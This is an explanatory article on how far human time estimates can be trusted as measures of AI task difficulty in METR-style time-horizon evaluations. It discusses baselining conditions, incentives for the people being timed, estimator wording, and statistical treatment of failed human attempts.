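# Validating human time estimates as measures of AI task difficulty

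## Why human time is used to rate tasks, and what needs checking

Evaluators of AI systems often rate a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to finish it, and then express a system's ability as the length of task it can complete. The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that has people and AI systems attempt the same software tasks. The scale depends entirely on the human times. METR got most of these by timing people, but a growing share are estimates. Validating the estimates means finding out how far they can be trusted, and for what purposes.

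### What a scale in human units adds

An ordinary benchmark reports the percentage of problems a system solves, and 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, describes two more problems. Benchmark creators often pick tasks because current AI systems fail at them, which skews any comparison with people. Systems also reach the top of each benchmark so quickly that no single benchmark can measure both GPT-2 and a system from 2025. Exam scores can also overstate what AI systems are able to do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) noted that AI systems already beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet by METR's own measurements, the best systems of that spring succeeded only half the time on software tasks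 that take people an hour or two.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that infer task difficulty and test-taker ability together from successes and failures. It can put very different systems on one scale without human data, but its units are arbitrary, so a gain of 1.3 units means nothing to an outsider. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the key idea of METR's plot is to anchor ability to an outside scale that people already understand, as the Lexile Framework does for reading. Cotra (2026), writing as a METR employee in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

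Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim like "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. An hour is a fixed amount of time for the person working, but whether each extra hour adds the same difficulty for a machine is an empirical question. Lewis's objection matters less for modest uses of the scale, such as ranking systems or describing roughly what size of job they can handle.

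### The time-horizon formula

A system's time horizon is the human time of tasks that the system will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR runs the system several times on every task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits this curve:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% time horizon in the same units, and the slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and because σ(0) = 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 50%.

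METR fits h and β separately for each system but fixes t, its measure of task difficulty, in advance from human data, whereas item response theory would estimate difficulty from the AI results. Tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as building crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate.

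With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the odds on a 15-minute task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. On a 4-hour task, the odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

If the 15-minute figure was a poor estimate and people actually need an hour, the predicted success rate for that task should have been 50%. The system will fail the task more often than expected from the 15-minute label, and those failures will lower the fitted h even though the system has not changed.

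Differences in the logarithms and horizons that publications use can confuse comparisons. Nguyen and Fithian take logarithms to base 2, and a slope of 1 in their units equals about 1.44 in natural logarithms, so the same example would give 88% and 12%. Some publications also report an 80% horizon, which METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, derives as h(1/4)^(1/β). For the system above, that is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. As a result, METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations, a system's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

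A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also implies even odds of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves much of what makes a task hard for AI unexplained. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants units of work that can't be trivially split up.

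### Logarithms and geometric means

METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, so on a linear axis all the tasks under an hour would be crowded together near zero. A better reason to use a logarithmic scale is that errors in time matter as ratios. An estimate that is off by ten minutes is useless for a five-minute task but excellent for an eight-hour one. On a log scale, guessing half the true time and guessing double are errors of equal size in opposite directions. The formula treats them the same way because it depends only on the ratio h/t.

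The same reasoning applies to combining several people's times. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, a factor of two from each, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues report that people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail of slow attempts. For such data, the geometric mean estimates the median person's time, while the slow attempts pull the ordinary mean above it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better. Using ordinary means instead would raise the averages by about 25%.

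A geometric mean can also turn a range into a single number. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, sorted tasks into bands such as "1 to 4 hours". Kwa and colleagues converted that band to √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

### Where the times come from

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | How METR set the time |
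|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Timed its own employees in a purpose-built web app |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Timed contracted professionals; researchers estimated 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Fixed the time and measured the score people reached |

A SWAA task might be to pick which of four files most likely contains a password. HCAST tasks range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to rewriting a trading simulator to run thirty times faster. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems with no natural finishing point, so its eight-hour length is a design decision. METR used the human attempts on these problems to set the score that counts as success.

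Most of these times come from baselines, which are timed attempts at a task by qualified people under set conditions. METR used over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The geometric mean of a task's successful baselines is its reference time, and anyone can check an estimate against it.

METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their length from other evidence, including baselines on similar tasks and quality-assurance runs that did not follow the strict baseline conditions. These estimates are better informed than guesses made without such evidence, but nobody had timed a full attempt at the tasks under those conditions.

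In 2025 those 21 tasks were about an eighth of the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and revised the human time of 26 existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228, or about 66 tasks, as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Measured times are much rarer among the longest tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, while the number of those with measured baselines fell from six to five.

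So the estimates cluster at the task lengths that now matter for the strongest systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes when AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) appeared, and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite a few weeks later. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra declined to take the 12 hours literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times and partly because there are so few of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

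Future tasks will be longer, and measuring them is expensive. Two baselines on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work even if every attempt succeeded. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR's original analysis treats every human time t as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data without that assumption and finds the growth rate robust and the individual horizons less so.

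The remaining source of task times is prediction. An evaluator can ask a language model how long a person would take, so nobody has to attempt or even read the task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* did this for a different benchmark and found that horizons doubled roughly every five months, not far from METR's seven. This agreement is weaker support for the predicted times than it looks, because tripling every estimate would not change the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also acknowledges that at least one pattern in its results might be an artefact of the language model's estimates.

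The other kind of prediction starts from AI results. An evaluator can infer a task's difficulty for AI from which systems succeed at it, then estimate the human time that usually goes with that difficulty. This estimate may help identify a mislabelled task, but it cannot be used as evidence that human time predicts AI success, because it was derived from AI success data.

### Four checks on an estimate

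Nguyen and Fithian set out a checklist for deciding whether time horizons measure what people take them to measure. One item is whether the human times mean the same thing from task to task and were measured well. They assume this holds and test other items. Anyone who relies on estimated times has to show that it holds, and four kinds of evidence are available for doing so.

The most direct check is to compare estimates with reference times on tasks that have both. Kwa and colleagues did this for six SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four tasks labelled "under 15 minutes" took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two tasks labelled one to four hours took between two and three hours. The labels put the two groups in the right order but were badly off for most of the short tasks. Six tasks are too few to establish much more than that. Accuracy checks also can't cover the tasks that most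 need an estimate, because those are too long or too hard to baseline.

Checking whether estimators agree doesn't require timing anyone on the task. If qualified people estimate that the same task takes 20 minutes, 3 hours and 2 days, no single estimate deserves much weight. Close agreement is less informative than disagreement, because people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake.

A third check is whether the estimates agree with other methods, such as a language model's prediction or the difficulty implied by AI results. Logic alone can sometimes reveal an error, without a human baseline. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

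The last property to check is predictive validity, or how well human time predicts whether AI systems succeed. The time-horizon formula depends on it, and even an accurate estimate can lack it. Kwa and colleagues gave AI systems and outside contractors a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories. One issue called for simple comments in ten Python files, and the repository's maintainers needed less than five minutes. An estimate of 5 minutes from someone who knew the code would have passed a check against the maintainers' time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so with β = 1 the formula predicts an 89% chance of success, but o1 scored zero on all eight attempts. No other system completed the task either.

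The contractor who tried the task took 93 minutes. With that value for t, o1's predicted chance of success drops to about 30%, and its failures are much less surprising. The contractor lacked context, meaning knowledge of the codebase, the organisation or past work that isn't in the task instructions. METR's baseliners normally lack it too. Two estimators could have differed by a factor of more than 18 and both been right about this task, if one pictured a maintainer and the other a contractor.

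## Deciding whose time is measured, and timing the attempts

Adding comments to ten files took maintainers five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. How long a task takes depends on who does it, what that person already knows, which tools they have, what counts as finished, and when the clock starts and stops. Evaluators need to specify all of this before they time anyone or ask for an estimate.

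Benchmark builders rarely write these conditions down. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Kang and colleagues then had people answer 960 such questions under four viewing conditions. Accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the worst condition and the best, and by as much as 24 points on a single benchmark. Thirteen of 20 AI models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. The study measured differences in accuracy, not completion time, but completion times are probably at least as sensitive to conditions.

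Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's. The same details would also be useful in reports of human time estimates.

### The choices to fix in advance

**Skill.** METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, though METR concedes in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster still. Other benchmarks use quite different people, so an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. The experts behind *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark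 of investment banking, consulting and legal work, average 12.9 years of experience. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed junior office workers because they wanted tasks that a firm would give to an assistant or intern.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where the relevant code is, and knows whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. Even a brilliant engineer lacks this context on their first day.

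Evaluators can also let experts learn the background before the clock starts. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, paid each of its 24 experts to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During that time, the experts saw only a high-level summary of their problem. Counting this preparation would turn a task with an eight-hour limit into one of 12 to 24 hours.

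**Tools.** METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and it discarded HCAST baselines in which people had used forbidden AI tools. It allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores there may be too high. *TasteVal* let its experts use an AI model for coding, but not for designing experiments or interpreting results. An estimator who regularly works with a coding assistant may well assume one is available unless the instructions rule it out.

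Recorded times depend on what counts as finished. HCAST baseliners had to reach a target score, which METR also used to decide whether an AI run succeeded. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a senior expert checked each piece of work and sent it back if it fell short, and timing continued until the expert accepted it. Yet the best human submission for each task averaged only 27.79 out of 100 under the benchmark's automatic scoring, and 29% of those submissions scored zero. The recorded times, 2.32 hours on average, therefore measure how long people need to satisfy an expert. Meeting the automatic scoring criteria, as the AI systems must, would presumably take people longer.

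The timing of the clock is the remaining choice, and METR handled it differently for its three collections of tasks.

### How METR timed people

For HCAST, baseliners worked on the same software platform as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. METR asked the baseliners to work as quickly as possible. Their measured time included reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

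That set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would be most of the measured time on a two-second task, so METR used a separate web app for the SWAA tasks. The timer started after employees had read the general instructions, so it covered only reading the question and answering it. Employees had one try at each multiple-choice question, to discourage guessing, but could keep trying a fill-in-the-blank question until they got it right or skipped it. METR collected four baselines for each multiple-choice task and three for each of the others.

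RE-Bench baseliners came from the same pool as HCAST's, but METR gave them eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. The average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours became the threshold for success. These tasks should be left out of any check on the accuracy of estimates, because their eight-hour rating reflects the time limit METR chose, and an estimator who says "eight hours" has only guessed that limit.

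Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the HCAST baselines. METR recruited its 140 baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful baselines per task. Witkin also quotes METR's HCAST paper as acknowledging that people sometimes received tasks only loosely aligned with their expertise. These are good reasons not to describe the results as times "for humans" in general. They matter less for validating estimates if the estimators have the same sort of person in mind, although three baselines still give a noisy reference time.

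Witkin's other complaint is about pay. METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It also paid two bonuses, both based on the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for that average time, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full hourly rate. Here is what someone on $80 an hour would earn for succeeding at a task that takes four hours on average:

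| Time taken | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, fastest | $160 | $160 | $320 | $640 | $320 |
| 4 hours | $320 | $160 | none | $480 | $120 |
| 6 hours | $480 | $160 | none | $640 | $107 |

Witkin is right that anyone who doesn't expect to be fastest earns more from a task by dragging it out. But they earn less per hour, which matters more to people who have other paid tasks waiting. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors who gave up early or guessed quickly so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. This behaviour creates a separate problem with failed attempts, but it makes widespread dawdling less likely. Timing the same tasks under two pay schemes would show whether the incentive to dawdle lengthens the measured times.

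Zhou and colleagues avoided rewarding slowness by paying a daily salary plus bonuses. Each day they ranked workers on speed and on getting their work accepted the first time, then raised pay by 50% for the top quarter and by 25% for the next group. Two people did each task, and a third did it too if one took more than 1.3 times as long as the other.

Pay can also distort time estimates for tasks that nobody baselined successfully. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's estimate for the contributor's task relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but reasonably dislikes the incentive, which a flat fee would remove.

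### Maintainers against contractors

METR's comparison on its own code is the best direct evidence of how much context matters, but it covers only six tasks. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal repository and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. The repository's maintainers fixed all six. Outside contractors attempted four, and three AI systems attempted all of them. Maintainers then graded the work as they would any proposed code change: 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

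| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score | Average score of OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing-file error) | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8 (reweighting a statistical procedure) | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | not attempted | | | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 | not attempted | | | 0 |
| 11 (comments in ten files) | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

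Kwa and colleagues summarise this as maintainers being 5 to 18 times faster. The lower end comes from issue 8, where the contractor's work still needed changes after 113 minutes, so the true ratio for finished work is higher. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, which suggests rounding. If the 5 minutes recorded for issue 1 were really 3, the ratio for that issue would be 27. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 also worked on a slightly different version of the task. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but the gap is too large for rounding alone to explain.

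The time-horizon formula gives a way to see which group's times fit the AI results better. With a slope of β = 1, and averaged over the four tasks that contractors attempted, it predicts the following:

| AI system | Time horizon | Predicted success, maintainer times | Predicted success, contractor times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
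| o1 | 39 minutes | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

The contractor times are clearly closer for all three systems, although an average score is not quite a success rate. Ordering the tasks by contractor time also fits the results for o1, which did well on the two shortest tasks and scored zero on the other two. With only four tasks, that split would happen by chance one time in six.

However, the contractors and the AI systems struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase, and one asked "what is DVC?" The AI systems consistently knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore predict AI success here without measuring what makes the tasks difficult for AI systems.

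METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It also says that its times probably overstate how long experts would need, because professionals know much more about their everyday work than a baseliner knows about a task. METR's January note says that different conventions for human baselines could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. On tasks like these, the change could be much larger than that.

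Adding a fixed amount to maintainer times may predict contractor times better than multiplying them by ten or so. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers on the four tasks, and these differences vary much less than the ratios. If unfamiliarity adds about 80 minutes to any task, a contractor would take 17 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute job, but only about 1.3 times as long on the 235-minute job that no contractor attempted. Four tasks that took maintainers either 5 or 20 minutes can't establish this, but the few SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR baselined fit the same pattern, since the labels were far below the measured times only on the quick fixes.

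### Reading time on short tasks

Even on self-contained tasks, people spend some of the measured time getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer. They also spent over a quarter of it reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic).

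A fixed overhead distorts short tasks far more than long ones. Suppose reading and submitting take four minutes on every task. Two minutes of real work then become a six-minute baseline, eight minutes become 12, and an hour becomes 64 minutes. Perfect estimates of the real work alone would appear too low by a factor of 3 on the shortest task, 1.5 on the next, and about 1.07 on the longest. An evaluator could easily conclude that people are bad at estimating short tasks.

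The overhead also makes short tasks look more alike. One task in this example involves four times as much work as another, but its baseline is only twice as long. If the reading is trivial for an AI system, the human times will hide much of the difference in difficulty.

Witkin treats the recordings as strong evidence that METR's baselines are inflated, which is only partly fair. Reading the request is part of any new piece of work, so that time belongs in the total, but people have to learn an unfamiliar submission system only because they are being tested. The published figure includes both. Evaluators could separate them by letting baseliners practise submitting beforehand and recording when each person finishes reading.

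### Wording the question for estimators

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which annotators used to estimate times for SWE-bench Verified, are more careful than most. Annotators had to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would need after "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". The instructions also list the steps to count: understanding the problem, arriving at a solution and writing the code.

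Even so, OpenAI's question doesn't match a METR baseline, so an annotator's estimate of 15 minutes and a baseliner's time of an hour can both be right. A baseliner who has never seen the codebase has to learn it while being timed. OpenAI's question excludes that time, and its list of steps doesn't mention testing. The annotators had also just studied the correct solution and its tests, which the imagined engineer would not have seen, and a fix usually looks quicker once you know where it goes.

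Even when a question specifies the person and the steps, estimators may give different kinds of numbers. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, had 423 software developers estimate four tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant. Of these, 37% meant the time they would need if they ran into no major problems, or almost none. Another 27% meant the most likely time, 9% a time they were unlikely to exceed, and 5% the median, which they were as likely to exceed as not. The remaining 22% couldn't say or meant something else. Answers varied just as widely among colleagues at the same company.

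These meanings can produce very different estimates. Suppose that people's times on a task are log-normal with a median of two hours, and that about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the median. Three estimators who agree completely about the task could then write down about 74 minutes (the most likely time), 120 minutes (the median) and 246 minutes (the time that only 15% of people exceed).

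The meaning of an estimate may also change with the size of the job. In a separate study, Jørgensen asked 42 software companies to estimate a simple system and a complex one, and to say how likely they were to exceed each estimate. For the complex system, 36% thought they were more than 80% likely to exceed their estimate, compared with 28% for the simple one. If people estimating AI tasks do the same, their estimates will be most optimistic for the longest tasks, where METR has few baselines to check them against.

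For estimates that will stand alongside METR-style baselines, an instruction could read:

> Imagine ten software engineers, each with about five years' experience in this kind of work. None has seen this codebase before. They have the task instructions, the supplied files and internet access, but cannot use AI tools or ask anyone for help. The clock starts when they open the instructions and stops when they submit work that passes the tests. Count reading, setting up, debugging and testing, but not breaks. Assume all ten succeed. After how many minutes of work will five of them have finished? Please answer before looking at any solution.

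Asking when five of the ten will have finished is a plain way to ask for the median, which the geometric mean of several baselines estimates. Assuming that all ten succeed matches METR's practice of averaging only successful attempts. An evaluator who also wants the maintainers' time should ask for it separately, changing only the sentence about the codebase, and keep the two sets of answers apart.

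It helps to have a few people do some of the tasks before collecting estimates for the rest, because they may find problems that an estimator who only reads the task could easily miss. For *APEX-Agents*, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch and found minor problems with the prompt, the scoring guide or the accompanying data in 10% of tasks.

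## Turning successful and failed attempts into one reference time

Even when evaluators fix every condition in advance, people take different amounts of time on the same task, and some never finish it. Evaluators still need a single reference time to check estimates against, and that time is itself an estimate, usually based on a handful of attempts.

For the HCAST tasks in METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful baselines out of roughly 460 attempts. The rest failed or were discarded by METR. The 76 tasks with any successes averaged just under four each, but METR counts a task as measured after a single success. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the longest is 18.5 hours.

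METR's March note estimates that about 80% of successful baselines fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of time. Averaging several attempts divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number of attempts. The 80% range is therefore a factor of 2.7 with one success, 2.0 with two, and about 1.6 with four. An estimate that differs by a factor of two from a reference time based on two successes may still be good.

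These ranges cover only random variation among people who succeeded. More baselines would not remove an error caused by leaving out everyone who failed.

### METR's rule and its bias

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful baselines and ignores the failures. Kwa and colleagues explain that using the failures properly would mean estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent, which would take far more baselines than METR could afford. They add that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR's pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or quit.

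The disadvantage is that slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience, so their times are left out and the average is too short. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If those tasks take people longer than their ratings, AI systems are more capable than their time horizons suggest, and METR may also be underestimating how fast they are improving.

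A simple model shows how large the bias could get. Suppose people's times are log-normal, with a standard deviation of ln 2 on the log scale, so about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of two of the median. Suppose also that everyone who hasn't finished after eight hours stops and counts as a failure.

| True median time | People who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of their times |
|---|---|---|
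| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.6 hours |

An estimator who correctly said 16 hours for the longest of these tasks would appear to have overestimated it almost threefold. METR's actual limit was looser than this. It paid people for up to eight hours per task, but some evidently worked longer, since measured times reach 18.5 hours. The table shows the direction of the error and how it grows with task length, but its size in METR's data is unknown.

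*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyses METR's human data, also points out that different engineers apparently succeeded at different tasks, so each task's time comes from the people who were best at it. An average baseliner with enough time to finish every task would presumably take longer.

### The human time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the usual success curve to the baseliners themselves and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours.

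Kwa and colleagues had expected a figure near eight hours, because about half of the people allowed eight hours for a task should finish it if its median time is eight hours. They think the measured figure is artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

The success-only rule probably also explains part of the gap. In the model above, the task that half of people finish has a true median of eight hours but a rating of only 4.6 hours. Even fully motivated people with an eight-hour limit would therefore appear to have a horizon of about 4.6 hours. For the horizon to drop from there to 1.5 hours, many people must still have failed for other reasons.

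The rest of the human curve supports METR's suspicion. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a 50% point of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38 per doubling of task length, which together imply an 80% human horizon of only about eight minutes. Professionals with five years' experience seem very unlikely to fail one in five eight-minute tasks if they were trying properly and the tasks suited them.

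The essay nevertheless argues that these human results are a better standard than a fixed 50% success rate. If people themselves succeed less often on longer tasks, an AI system could outperform people at every length and still have a short 50% horizon. The essay proposes finding the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the baseliners, which is where the two fitted curves cross:

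log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

Here h₁ and β₁ are the AI system's 50% horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are the human ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but it was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

METR's analysis of AI failures gives the essay some unintended support. Kwa and colleagues classified 16 of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 as premature abandonment of the task. METR counts these runs as failures, yet it excuses people who quit early. The two cases aren't quite the same, because the baseliners could earn more by moving on and o1 had no such reason to stop. Still, it isn't obvious that every person who gave up could have done the task.

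The crossing point is too sensitive to be useful with the current data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost equal to the human 0.38, so the denominator of the formula was close to zero and the crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. With the essay's hypothetical group of better-motivated people, who succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks where the fitted curve for METR's baseliners gives 22%, Opus 4.5's crossing point falls to 36 minutes. The essay warns against taking the 840,000-year figure literally and calls for better human baselines.

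The case for comparing AI systems with real human success rates is strong in principle, but the failed human attempts in METR's data are too poor a measure of what people can do. The crossing-point method also places tasks using only the times of successful attempts, so it doesn't correct the reference times.

### One task, several answers

Suppose three people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 3 hours, and the third stops without success after 6 hours. METR's rule gives √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours.

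The ordinary mean of the successes is 2.5 hours. The difference is small here because the two times are close together. Across METR's tasks the difference is about 25%, roughly as expected for three or four log-normal times with a standard deviation of 0.78. Both means exclude the person who failed.

**Survival analysis** is a set of statistical methods for data in which some of the waiting times are incomplete. Medical researchers use it when a study ends while some patients are still alive, since they know only that those patients lived past the end of the study. A censored attempt gives the same kind of information, in this case that the third person needed more than 6 hours.

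To use that information, an evaluator assumes a shape for the distribution of times and looks for the median that makes all three results most likely. With a log-normal distribution, the quantity to maximise is:

f(2) × f(3) × P(T > 6)

The density f(t) measures how likely someone is to finish at around time t, and P(T > 6) is the probability that someone needs more than 6 hours. A low median makes the two successes likely but the 6-hour failure unlikely. With a standard deviation of ln 2, the median that best fits all three attempts is about 3.8 hours.

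That answer is the same as if the third person had finished after about 9.1 hours, since the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9.1 is 3.8. Counting them as finished when they stopped would give only 3.3 hours.

Three attempts are too few to estimate the standard deviation, so it has to come from other tasks. METR's value of 0.78 would raise the answer to 3.9 hours, and a value of ln 3 would raise it to 4.3 hours. METR calculated its figure from successes alone, so it probably understates how much people vary, but the result isn't very sensitive to this.

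A different approach is to ask how much human time one success costs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, adjusts for success rates in this way. It defines a task's length as the expected time spent if people try one after another until someone succeeds. If each person succeeds with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so:

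expected time = average successful time + ((1 − p)/p) × average failed time

In the example, p is 2/3, so there is half a failure per success, and the answer is 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 hours. Dividing all 11 hours worked by the two successes gives the same figure.

METR often had less information than this. For OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, it had the lengths of human demonstrations and an overall human success rate of 72.36%, so it multiplied each length by 1/0.7236, or about 1.38. This method is exact only if failed attempts last as long as successful ones on average. In the three-person example, it would give 3.75 hours from the 2.5-hour mean, instead of 5.5.

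The adjustment can be much larger on hard questions. For the AIME, an American mathematics competition, METR assumed success rates from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, where each success would take ten attempts on average. METR did not adjust the times in its own software suite, again because it considered many of the failures irrelevant to AI. It acknowledges that this may bias its software horizons downwards compared with those in other domains. A 38% correction hardly matters for OSWorld, since horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks.

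When someone quits early, the results also change very differently depending on the method. The last column below shows the results if the third person gives up after one hour instead of six.

| Method | Failure after 6 hours | Failure after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Ordinary mean of successes | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Censored log-normal fit | 3.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
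| Total time divided by successes | 5.5 hours | 3.0 hours |

People who quit early barely change the times estimated by survival analysis, because most people would have needed more than an hour anyway. This weakens METR's case for discarding the attempts of everyone who made a quick guess and moved on.

### Which answer to use

These methods measure different things, and whether an estimate looks accurate can depend on which one sets the reference time. An estimate of 4 hours for the example task would be 63% too high by METR's rule, 5% too high by the censored fit, and 27% too low by total time per success.

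Averaging only the successful attempts is right when the failures provide no information about how long the task takes. If a web developer accepts a cryptography task by mistake and fails, the attempt shouldn't count, because the reference time is meant to describe qualified people. Ideally, an evaluator should decide who is qualified before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to assume that anyone who failed lacked the expertise.

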